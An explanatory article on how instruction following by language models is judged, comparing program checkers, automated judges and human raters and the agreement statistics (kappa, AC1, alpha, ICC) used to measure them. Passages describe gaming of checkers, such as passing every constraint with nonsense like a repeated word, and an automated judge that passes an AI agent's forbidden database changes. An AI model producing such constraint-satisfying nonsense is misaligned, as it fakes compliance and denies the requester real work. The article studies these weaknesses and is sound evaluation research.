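# Rater Agreement and Ambiguity in Judging Whether an AI Followed Instructions

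## How is it decided that an AI followed an instruction, and how is agreement between judges measured?

Instruction following is an AI model's ability to do what a person asks. The companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, measure this ability and train their models to improve it. Both require a judge, either a person or a program, to decide whether a response followed the instructions.

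Some instructions are trivial to check and others are very hard, and one short request can include both kinds. Suppose a tenant types, "Write a persuasive letter to my landlord in under 200 words." A short program can check the length by counting words, but a person or another AI model has to judge whether the letter is persuasive. That judge will have to do some guessing, because the tenant has not said what she wants the landlord to do.

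Researchers call the word limit a verifiable constraint, meaning a requirement that a program can test. The demand for persuasion makes the request as a whole open-ended: no short program could test whether a response fulfilled it. Some benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) mix the two on purpose. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, ask models to draft documents to a detailed outline. In one task, about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to be in German, contain the word "tournament" at least three times, and discuss what the championships mean to the sport worldwide. A program counts the word. A language model decides whether the discussion is there. (The German for "tournament" is *Turnier*, so a perfectly natural German text could fail the count.)

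### Who judges

A checker is a program that passes or fails a response by a fixed rule. The best-known checkers are those of IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints on things like length, keywords and format. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), checkers have two advantages, that they run at any scale and that their results are reproducible. But a checker tests only its own constraint. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) point out in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a model can pass IFEval items with nonsense, so long as the nonsense avoids commas and the letter "c".

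Raters, the people who judge responses, are usually strangers to the requester, the person who gave the instruction and whose wishes it expresses. Careful studies try to keep other influences out of the grading. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a paper on search engines, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors with degrees in the relevant subjects to grade documents. At least three contractors graded each document, without knowing which system had ranked it or what label the benchmark had given it.

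An automated judge is a language model prompted or trained to judge another model's responses. It costs far less than a human rater and can cover things that a checker can't. Its verdicts depend a good deal on the prompt. One prompt in *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) gives the judge a text and a single criterion and requires a YES or NO answer, with the rule that even a minor inaccuracy rules out a YES. If the criterion is that every sentence addresses the reader as "you", one sentence that doesn't is enough for a NO. A more lenient prompt could well produce different verdicts from the same model on the same text.

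*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, so that an impression formed on one criterion does not affect the next. The judge returns MET, UNMET, or a third answer for when the response doesn't contain enough information to decide, and adds a sentence or two of explanation. Several models can vote, and the user chooses whether to require a majority or a unanimous vote. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the explanations are rationalizations after the fact and do not replace human review.

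### What form the verdict takes

In a pairwise comparison, the judge says which of two responses is better. A criterion verdict is a yes-or-no judgment on one stated requirement, such as whether a letter to a landlord is under 200 words or whether it asks for something specific. A written list of such criteria is a rubric. InFoBench, an early example, breaks 500 instructions down into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. Judges also give grades, for instance from 1 to 5, which fall between pairwise comparisons and criterion verdicts.

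Comparisons are good at separating responses of nearly equal quality, where yes-or-no answers often tie. Their weakness is that they don't tell anyone whether either response did what the requester asked. The tenant's letter can win because the other letter was worse. The mathematics has the same gap in it. Statisticians commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response *i* beats response *j* is

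$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

where θ is a response's score. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Add ten to every score and all the predictions stay the same, so a set of scores for letters to landlords and a set for wedding speeches have no common zero.

Schmidt and colleagues used comparisons to rank the documents found for each search query, then used five yes-or-no criteria, the same for every query, to put all the rankings on one scale. The second step raised the correlation between a query's average score and the average grade that people gave its documents from 0.538 to 0.795. The criteria carried information that the comparisons lacked, so 75% agreement on comparisons does not mean the same thing as 75% agreement on criteria. Two raters might agree completely on which letter is better and disagree on whether either is persuasive.

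### What developers do with the verdicts

Developers add up verdicts to get benchmark scores. They also use verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards responses that earned high rewards and away from those that earned low ones. Often they use the same score for both. For example, Goldstein and colleagues compute a weighted sum of passes, with 10% of the weight on the document's structure and 90% on its content, and use it both to rank models and to train them.

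The rule for combining verdicts on individual criteria can matter as much as the verdicts themselves. *Rufus-Air* (2026) gives a model a positive reward in training only if the response meets every criterion. Mehta and colleagues instead average over the required criteria, so a response that meets 28 of 30 earns most of the reward rather than none. For their public leaderboard, though, they count a task as passed only when the response meets every criterion, and the best model in June 2026 passed 40.4% of tasks. A model can meet most criteria and still pass few tasks. Their typical prompt has 19 criteria, and a model that met each of them 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 38% of such prompts. Judging errors accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly failed 5% of criteria, independently, would reject about 62% of flawless responses to a 19-criterion prompt.

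This kind of judging matters to a claim about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. The claim is that people can check whether an AI has fulfilled a near-term request because there is a ground truth, a fact about whether it did what was asked that doesn't depend on who is judging. It also holds that nobody can check long-run values, meaning what a very capable AI should aim at over decades, because no such truth is within anyone's reach.

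If the first half is right, competent judges working separately should mostly reach the same verdicts. Researchers can measure this agreement, but the obvious method is misleading.

### Two judges and the problem of chance

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It overstates how well judges agree because some matches happen by chance. Two judges who decide by coin toss will match on about half the items, and two who each pass 90% of responses at random will match on about 82%.

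Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, and most studies still use it. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement that two raters reached, $P_o$, with the agreement that chance alone would produce, $P_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

For yes-or-no verdicts, $P_e$ is the product of the two raters' pass rates plus the product of their fail rates. The denominator of the fraction is the most agreement beyond chance that is possible, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the raters reached. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when the raters agree less often than chance would predict.

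Suppose two raters, A and B, agree on 90 of 100 responses. If each passes half of the responses, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If each passes 90 of the responses, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. The table shows both cases and a third in which A passes every response, and it also gives an alternative statistic, AC1.

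| 100 responses | Each passes 50 | Each passes 90 | A passes 100, B passes 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 | 90 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement, for kappa | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Chance agreement, for AC1 | 50% | 18% | 9.5% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

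The same 90% agreement is worth much less when passes are common because the raters can still disagree about many of the fails. When each rater passes 90 of 100 responses, B fails only five of the ten that A fails. A fail from one rater then predicts a fail from the other only half the time, which is a problem for anyone relying on them to catch bad responses. Percent agreement hides this because 85 of the 90 agreements are passes.

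Verdicts in this field are usually lopsided toward passing, because strong models meet most of the constraints they are given. On the *LIFT* tasks that include an outline, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1. Two judges who each passed a random 96% of responses without reading them would agree on about 92% of them.

Many statisticians nevertheless think that kappa falls too far in such cases, and they call the effect the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme example in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, where three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomized individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04. Nearly all the trials had randomized individuals, and one evaluator classified all 57 that way.

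Kilem Gwet, a statistician, attributed this problem to kappa's chance term, which is calculated as if raters passed responses at their usual rates whatever the response. Gwet assumed that raters guess only when they are unsure how to classify something, so chance explains much less of their agreement. For two raters and yes-or-no verdicts, his AC1 keeps the form of kappa but sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average of the two pass rates. This never exceeds 50%, and it shrinks as verdicts become lopsided, while kappa's chance term grows. When each rater passes 90% of responses and they agree on 90%, chance agreement is 18% and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. AC1 was also 0.88 for the clinical trials. Some papers therefore report AC1 alongside kappa or instead of it.

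Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), including Gwet, compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorder in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* and concluded that AC1 is better. Zec and colleagues suggest that it might always be the right choice. That advice goes too far for judging AI responses. In the last column of the table, rater A passes every response, which A could have done without reading any of them, and AC1 is still 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues have a real case with the same proportions. Of ten patients seen by two clinicians, one clinician diagnosed dependent personality disorder in a single patient and the other in none, which gives a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. They prefer the 0.89 because it stays close to the percentage of agreement. But nothing in those ten patients shows that the second clinician would have recognized the disorder. Kappa's 0 is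 harsh, but it is about right as a measure of how much evidence there is that the two clinicians can tell a case from a non-case.

It is sensible to report percent agreement, kappa and the pass rate together. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) pairs raw agreement with chance-corrected figures because, on some safety-testing questions, nearly every verdict is "no", and a low kappa may then result from that imbalance rather than from erratic judging. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, also suggest reporting two or more measures. They add that kappas from different studies can't be reliably compared, because each depends on how common passes were.

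The adjectives used to describe agreement can also mislead. Papers often describe a kappa with a scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves conceded that the cut-offs were arbitrary. Geijer and colleagues consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. One problem is that when each rater passes 90 of a hundred responses, the same verdicts can be "moderate" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

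### More than two raters, and grades instead of verdicts

Cohen's kappa works for exactly two raters. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number. Suppose $R$ raters each put item $i$ into one of several categories, and $n_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$. The agreement on that item is the share of pairs of raters who match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{R(R-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

If three raters all pass the tenant's letter, $P_i$ is 1. If two pass it and one fails it, one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all items replaces $P_o$ in Cohen's formula. For $P_e$, Fleiss pools all the raters' verdicts, squares the share that each category received, and adds the squares. The method requires the same number of ratings for every item.

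Krippendorff's alpha drops that requirement, which helps when different people have rated different responses. It starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For yes-or-no verdicts it is 0 or 1. For grades it is often the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. In *Counting on Consensus*, a useful survey of these measures, James (2026) writes that alpha is equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters give categorical labels and no ratings are missing. Geijer and colleagues correctly match it instead with Scott's pi, an older statistic that pools the two raters' pass rates. Alpha and Cohen's kappa differ only slightly when the raters pass similar numbers of responses. If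 two raters each pass 90 of 100 responses and disagree on 10, alpha is 0.447 and Cohen's kappa is 0.444. If one passes all 100 and the other passes 90, alpha is about −0.05 and Cohen's kappa is 0.

For grades on a numerical scale, many studies use the intraclass correlation. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains it as the variance from real differences between the items, divided by that variance plus the variance from error. In the paper's made-up example, six patients' true spinal flexibility has a variance of 9.6 and the measurement error has a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / 22.4 = 0.43. The paper classifies values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good and above 0.9 as excellent.

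The ratio depends on the items as well as the raters. With an error variance of 1, a batch of letters whose quality varies by 1 gives 0.5, and a more mixed batch whose quality varies by 3 gives 0.75, though the raters are no better. The intraclass correlation also comes in ten forms, which can give different answers on the same data. Two of the choices behind them matter most to a reader:

- Does the figure describe one rater or the average of several? If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.75 by the standard formula. A study that reports the second number hasn't found better raters.
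- Does it measure absolute agreement or only consistency? If one rater always grades a point lower than another, the two are perfectly consistent and never once agree.

### What agreement cannot show

All of these statistics compare judges with each other, not with the truth. James notes that agreement shows reliability, not validity, and that raters can agree closely because their guidelines are crude or biased. An automated judge can be an extreme case of reliability without validity. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which an AI agent could change airline and retail records. When shown the same conversation twice, the automated judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time. It matched the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final state of the database with a correct answer, only 56.2% of the time. In 11 conversations,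 human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy forbade. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of them, depending on the run, even when it had the policy document in its prompt. The judge saw only the conversation, and a polite conversation about a forbidden cancellation reads much like one about an allowed cancellation.

Middling agreement is harder to interpret, because two different situations produce the same number. For example, two raters might give yes-or-no verdicts on a large set of responses, half of which deserve a pass, and agree on 70%.

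Perhaps every response has a correct verdict and raters sometimes get it wrong. If each rater is right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, two raters agree, by both being right or both being wrong, 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of the time.

Or 60% of the responses may have no settled answer because the request allows either verdict. Two raters judging at random would agree on those half the time. If they always agreed on the other 40%, where the answer is plain, total agreement would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 70%.

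Kappa is 0.4 in both situations, so it can't distinguish them. Mixtures of the two can also produce 70% agreement, for example when 30% of the responses have no settled answer and raters are right about the rest 88% of the time. But the claim about near-term requests depends on which situation is real. If the raters are fallible, each response has a correct answer, and a majority vote of three raters would find it about 91% of the time. If most responses have no settled answer, the result of a vote on those responses is chance, however many raters take part.

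Adding a third rater doesn't help tell the two situations apart. With yes-or-no verdicts, three raters either all agree, so that three pairs match, or split two to one, so that one pair matches. The rate of pairwise agreement therefore determines the rate of unanimity, and 70% agreement means 55% unanimity in either situation. The difference in unanimity is slight with four raters and clear with ten. Ten fallible raters would be unanimous on about 13% of the responses, whereas ten raters would be unanimous on about 40% if 40% of the responses were clear-cut and the rest a toss-up.

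Even with ten raters, a five-to-five split is ambiguous. The response may have no correct verdict, or it may have one that is too hard for the raters to find, perhaps because it depends on a point of tenancy law that none of them knows. More verdicts can't distinguish these two cases. That requires other evidence, such as the tenant's answer when asked, or whether raters change their minds once someone shows them what they missed.

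## How reliable are verdicts when a program can check the instruction?

Among near-term requests, those a program can check should be the most likely to have a ground truth. A program that checks whether a letter has fewer than 200 words returns the same verdict each time it runs on the same letter, so there is no disagreement for kappa to measure. But that verdict can still be wrong about what the requester asked for, and researchers who have audited checkers have found a fair number of such errors.

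### How IFEval reaches a verdict

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built IFEval from instructions that a short program can verify, such as "write in more than 400 words". They wanted to avoid human raters, who were expensive and slow and whose verdicts nobody could reproduce exactly, and AI judges, which might be biased or not good enough for the job. They identified 25 types of instruction, covering length (in words, sentences or paragraphs), keywords, letter case, commas, the language of the response, its opening or closing words, and its layout.

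Each type of instruction has its own checker, and each prompt comes with settings for the checkers it needs. One prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words on sleeping well. Its settings are the relation "at least" and the number 400, and the checker counts the words and compares the total with that minimum. The verdict is right only if the prompt, the checker and the settings all match, and the checker can't detect a mismatch.

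IFEval measures prompt-level accuracy, which counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets all of its constraints, and instruction-level accuracy, which counts each constraint separately. Each has a strict and a loose version, making four scores. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four, while *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt-level strict score, the most demanding. On that score, OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 95.9% by late 2025, compared with 61.6% for a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

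Scores that high may mean that models have learned IFEval's 25 constraint types rather than the general skill. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues tested this with IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), they report that most models overfit to a small set of familiar constraints and struggle with new ones.

Models also struggle with familiar constraints in unfamiliar settings. Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, put IFEval-style rules into function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software, and no model scored above 80%. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, combined tool use with an average of seven kinds of program-checked constraint per task. None of nine models completed more than 20% of the tasks while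 obeying every constraint. The models failed here, not the checkers, but these results mean that the 95.9% score on 25 kinds of constraint does not show how well models follow checkable instructions in general.

### Strict and loose scoring

A checker needs a definition of what counts as the response. Strict scoring uses the text exactly as the model produced it, while loose scoring also tests edited copies. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 59 constraint types in Brazilian Portuguese, describes a loose scoring procedure in which the program removes the first line, the last line or the formatting marks, and the response passes a constraint if any version satisfies it. This is meant to avoid failing a good answer because the model added a heading or a closing remark.

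The choice between strict and loose scoring can change a model's score considerably. One CAPITU prompt told the model to begin with the word *Observando* ("observing"). Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 put a heading above its text and began both the heading and the first sentence with *Observando*, but the strict checker failed it on that constraint because the first character was the "#" that marks a heading. The model made the same kind of mistake on 13 prompts, and its overall score was 73.5% under strict scoring and 84.0% under loose. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, scored 98.5% under both.

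Neither rule is correct for every requester. Someone reading the text in a chat window sees a heading that begins with the right word and has no complaint, but someone whose software reads the first word of the output gets a stray "#". It isn't clear from the prompt which of them is asking.

Loose scoring can also pass a response that fails under every reading of the prompt. Suppose the tenant wants at least 100 words and no commas, and the letter has 102 words, ending with the line "Yours sincerely, Ana". The full text passes the length check. The copy without its last line has 99 words and no commas, so it passes the comma check. Loose scoring therefore counts both constraints as met, although no single version of the letter meets both.

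### When the checker is wrong

Dong and colleagues reviewed IFEval's prompts and sorted the faults into four classes:

- **The program can't test the stated constraint.** One prompt asks for the character "#" at least four times, but the letter-counting program accepted only the letters a to z. Another asks for at least five sections, and the program required exactly five.
- **The settings contradict the prompt.** One prompt requires the letter "o" at least six times, and the settings say fewer than six. An obedient response fails and a disobedient one passes.
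- **The prompt has a misleading typo.** One asks for exactly six asterisks and then displays seven.
- **The constraints contradict each other.** One prompt tells the model to repeat the request word for word, commas included, and to use no commas.

Dong and colleagues list 49 revised prompts, about 9% of the benchmark. Most of the faults would rarely affect a verdict. In 29 of the prompts, the only problem is that a demand for all capitals or all lowercase didn't specify English, which the program assumes. Eleven prompts have serious faults, five with contradictory settings and six with contradictory constraints. A model that followed every prompt exactly wherever possible would still fail all eleven, so it could not score above 98%. They corrected the prompts before testing GPT-5, but an error of this size could matter when comparing models on any leaderboard, since their three best models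 were within 1.6 points of one another.

They repaired the contradictory settings by rewriting the prompts to match, so "at least six" became "less than six". That is reasonable in a benchmark, since nobody needed a particular number of "o"s. With a real request, the user's words take priority, so the program would have to change instead. In both cases people found the fault by reading the prompt, which gave them a standard for judging the checker. Programs that test AI-written code also depend on someone's reading of the request.

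Bonás and colleagues measured how often checkers err. They drew 100 verdicts, 53 passes and 47 failures, on responses from six models, and a person judged each response without knowing the program's verdict. The person and the program agreed on 92, for a kappa of 0.84. In all eight disagreements, the program had failed the response and the person passed it.

Five of the eight cases involved bulleted lists. The prompt asked only for a list in bullet format, but the researchers' software that generated the prompt had also picked a minimum number of bullets at random and put it in the checker's settings, where the model couldn't see it. Two more came from the Portuguese word *nos*, which can be the pronoun "us" or a contraction meaning "in the". The program mistook the *nos* in the Portuguese for "in the moments" for a forbidden first-person pronoun. In the last case, the program's list of connecting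 words was missing one that the response used.

In all eight cases the response had done what the prompt said, and an attentive reader could tell. The errors therefore suggest that the checker is fallible, not that such requests lack a ground truth. The checker's consistency makes matters worse in one respect, because running it again reproduces the mistake.

Bonás and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are lower bounds because they found no wrong passes, and they estimate that repairs would add one or two points for most models. But 53 passes checked by a single annotator are limited evidence for this. If one pass in twenty were wrong, a sample of 53 would still contain no wrong passes about 7% of the time. The failures deserve more suspicion, since eight of the 47 (17%) were wrong.

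Even a word count depends on a convention. CAPITU's program strips punctuation before splitting the text at spaces, while the program in another benchmark, WISE, only splits at spaces. In the sentence "Rent is due - please fix the boiler", CAPITU's program counts seven words and WISE's counts eight, because the dash stands alone. If a user had asked for exactly seven words, the sentence would pass CAPITU's check and fail WISE's. With a limit of 200 words, the convention rarely matters unless the text is close to the limit. A request for "around 450 words" is harder to check because the program needs a tolerance and the user hasn't given one.

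Someone therefore has to judge the checking programs, and benchmark builders now put real work into this. For CCTU, a language model wrote the code that tests each constraint, and graduate students reviewed the code one after another until two in a row found no fault. Dong and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to screen new test prompts, gave it the checkers' code to read, and found that it caught 2,997 of 3,000 deliberately flawed cases. People and automated judges still make judgments, but only once, before any response arrives.

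### The same requirement in different words

Even when every verdict on individual responses is right, the conclusion that a model follows a kind of instruction can be wrong, because a benchmark usually words each constraint in only one way.

In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on 48 IFEval prompts with word limits. They rewrote each prompt with every limit from 50 to 800 words, in steps of ten, using "at least", "at most" and "around" in turn. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" was enough to make the model fail on many prompts.

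IFEval++ adds nine variants to each of the 541 IFEval prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless extra constraint that the checker ignores, and three slightly change the constraint or the task, for instance from "at least 400 words" to "around 450". Its measure, reliable@10, gives credit for a prompt only if the model passes all ten versions. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 61.6% to 27.9%.

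Part of that drop is expected, because passing ten versions is harder than passing one. A model that passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures must cluster on certain prompts. Results for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B roughly separate the effect of repetition from the effect of changing the prompt. The model passed 92.1% of the original prompts. When Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, it passed all ten runs on 85.6% of them. It passed all ten different versions for 71.0% of prompts. Repetition alone lowered the pass rate by 6.5 points, and changing the prompt lowered it by a further 14.6. Of the three kinds of change, rewording lowered pass rates least for most models. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings 90.4% of the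 time.

The variants in IFEval++ don't all ask for the same thing, so the drop can't be attributed to wording alone. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed WISE to isolate the effect of wording. They wrote 100 short factual tasks, each requiring an answer of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, and stated the length requirement in several ways while keeping the task, the number and the checker fixed. Thirteen models answered each version three times. The table shows results for eleven, omitting two Gemini models whose recorded answers were only a few words long whatever the target.

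| Wording of the requirement | Responses with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" | 50.1% |
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.5% |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" | 46.9% |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words" | 40.8% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words" | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 28.9% |

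Negative phrasing doesn't fully explain the differences, since the double negative did as well as the plain instruction. Some positive wordings also lowered compliance. With nine of the models, a longer positive sentence lowered it by 6.7 points, and a positive sentence that put the number at the end lowered it by 18.2. The effect of a wording can also vary with the requirement. When models had to return only correctly formatted JSON, a standard format for structured data, the "avoid" version had the highest compliance of the three versions tested.

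The ranking of the models also changed. In a second run, Zhan and colleagues included the wording "Use no word count except N", which lowered compliance to 18.7%, from 49.2% for the plain instruction. Among pairs of models that were not tied under either wording, 24.1% swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place, with 80.7%, to fifth, with 24.0%. A developer choosing between models based on one wording might well choose differently based on another.

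Zhan and colleagues checked whether the wordings differed in meaning, which would justify the models treating them differently. They showed five annotators six of the wordings, at all four lengths, and asked whether each required exactly N words. For every wording, at least 90% of the answers were yes. All the answers were yes for both the plain instruction and "Your answer should have no length other than N words", yet the models complied 12.2 points less often with the second. Since the annotators understood both wordings the same way, the gap was the models' error.

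The annotators' answers are another case of the kappa paradox, because kappa is low even though 94% of the answers were yes. Zhan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.54, but their breakdown by annotator implies that it is 0.17 at most. Only seven of the 120 answers were no, so chance agreement is about 89%. However those seven were distributed, pairs of annotators can't have agreed more than about 91% of the time on average.

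### What a pass leaves out

All of this concerns the checkable part of a request. Suppose the tenant, still hoping for a persuasive letter, adds that it must mention heating at least twice and contain no commas. Here is a letter that meets every constraint a program can test:

> Heating heating.

The response is under 200 words, contains the keyword twice, and has no commas. Bonás and colleagues give a similar example. If a prompt asks for an 80-word summary of the novel *Dom Casmurro*, a model can write *resumo*, the Portuguese for "summary", 80 times and receive a perfect score. Both verdicts are correct, but neither response is useful to the requester. Training a model on such verdicts would not reward a real summary more than the repeated word.

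Their remedy was to bring back an automated judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored each response for coherence from 0 to 1, and the final score combined that figure, $C$, with the share of constraints met, $I$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2I + C}{3}$$

The repeated word gets 0.67 if the judge gives it no credit for coherence. If a request asks for exactly 80 words, an excellent summary of 81 words fails the only constraint, so $I$ is 0. Even with perfect coherence, the summary scores 0.33, half as much as the repeated word. Every model tested averaged above 0.9 for coherence, and the researchers concede that the judge may not be able to tell good responses from mediocre ones. No human rater checked the judge's scores.

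Dong and colleagues defend the narrower approach by arguing that meeting the constraints is necessary, though not sufficient, for following the whole prompt. That is true when the number is a hard limit, such as the size of a box on a form, but doubtful when it is a rough indication, as it often is when people ask for "an 80-word summary". The checker can't determine from the prompt which kind of number it has.

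Checkers also have no good way to score a clarifying question. Skripko noticed that Anthropic's newest models were much more likely than others to ask the user for clarification before calling a function, often because the function required a format the user hadn't mentioned. Asking may be the right response, but the benchmark could only score a completed call, so Skripko instructed every model never to ask.

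Checkers are also reliable partly because benchmark builders start with what a program can test and write prompts around it. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints can seem contrived, and that many constraints in real requests have no easily verifiable ground truth. CAPITU's designers deliberately left out instructions such as "use formal register" and "avoid clichés" because no list of words could determine whether a response followed them. By the same rule, they would have kept the tenant's word limit and left out "persuasive".

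## How often do people agree about open-ended requests?

No program can determine whether a letter is persuasive, so researchers ask people. When two people compare a pair of responses to an open-ended request, they typically choose the same one about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. When they answer a yes-or-no question about a single response, published agreement is often near 90% or higher. Much of that difference comes from how researchers ask the question and count the answers.

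### Choosing the better of two responses

The early figures come from OpenAI's work on training models with human judgments. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), hired labelers picked the better of two summaries, and two labelers agreed about 72% of the time. The researchers also compared summaries, and agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the easiest, where one was written by a model and the other by a person.

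In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to a much wider range of requests and used it to build InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The roughly 40 who had passed a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a separate group from the same suppliers who hadn't taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. The test selected people who could spot harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, and it evidently didn't increase agreement.

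Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to work out what those customers meant. Ouyang and colleagues told them to skip prompts whose task was very unclear, which probably kept the least clear requests out of the 73% agreement figure. They also acknowledge that a contractor's reading could differ from what the customer intended. Two contractors who misread a prompt in the same way still count as agreeing.

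*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in categories such as writing, role-play and coding. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models and could call a tie. On the first part, two raters gave the same verdict 63% of the time when ties counted as a verdict, and 81% of the time when ties were left out. On the second part, they agreed 67% and 82% of the time.

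### Professionals judging professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on requests much closer to paid work. OpenAI recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, to write 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a professional's finished work. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

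Other professionals in the same occupation compared deliverables for 220 of the tasks without being told who or what had produced them. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A grader's verdict $H$ was 1 for preferring the model's work, 0 for preferring the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders was

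$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if one chose a tie and the other had a preference. The average was 70.8%, while graders choosing among the three verdicts at random would average 56%. Patwardhan and colleagues say that kappa and alpha are less applicable because the verdicts are ordered. But Krippendorff's alpha can handle ordered grades, so this is a weak reason to leave it out, and a chance-corrected figure would have helped.

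They also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time by the same measure, about five points less often than the professionals agreed with each other. That figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't handle reliably, for example because they required internet access. The grader agreed with the professionals less on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

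The professionals agreed with each other most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to distinguish from a human's. Agreement can therefore fall because responses have improved, even if the graders haven't changed.

Losing a comparison is also weak evidence that a response failed to do the job. When other professionals re-examined GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human's, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% they found the model's work better. The largest group, nearly all the rest, were "acceptable but subpar". Two professionals can agree that two reports are usable but disagree about which is better.

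By the professionals' own account, vague requests don't explain most of the disagreement. They rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, 8% as underspecified and 3% as overspecified. Agreement was 70.8%, about 29 points short of perfect. If each task counts equally, the underspecified ones could account for at most eight of those points, even if graders always gave opposite verdicts on them. But "well specified" meant only that the instructions were as clear and detailed as professionals expect in real work. A request can meet that standard and still leave unclear whether the client wants a short report or a thorough one.

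In a further experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment did not measure whether graders agreed less often, which would be the most useful thing to know about underspecified requests.

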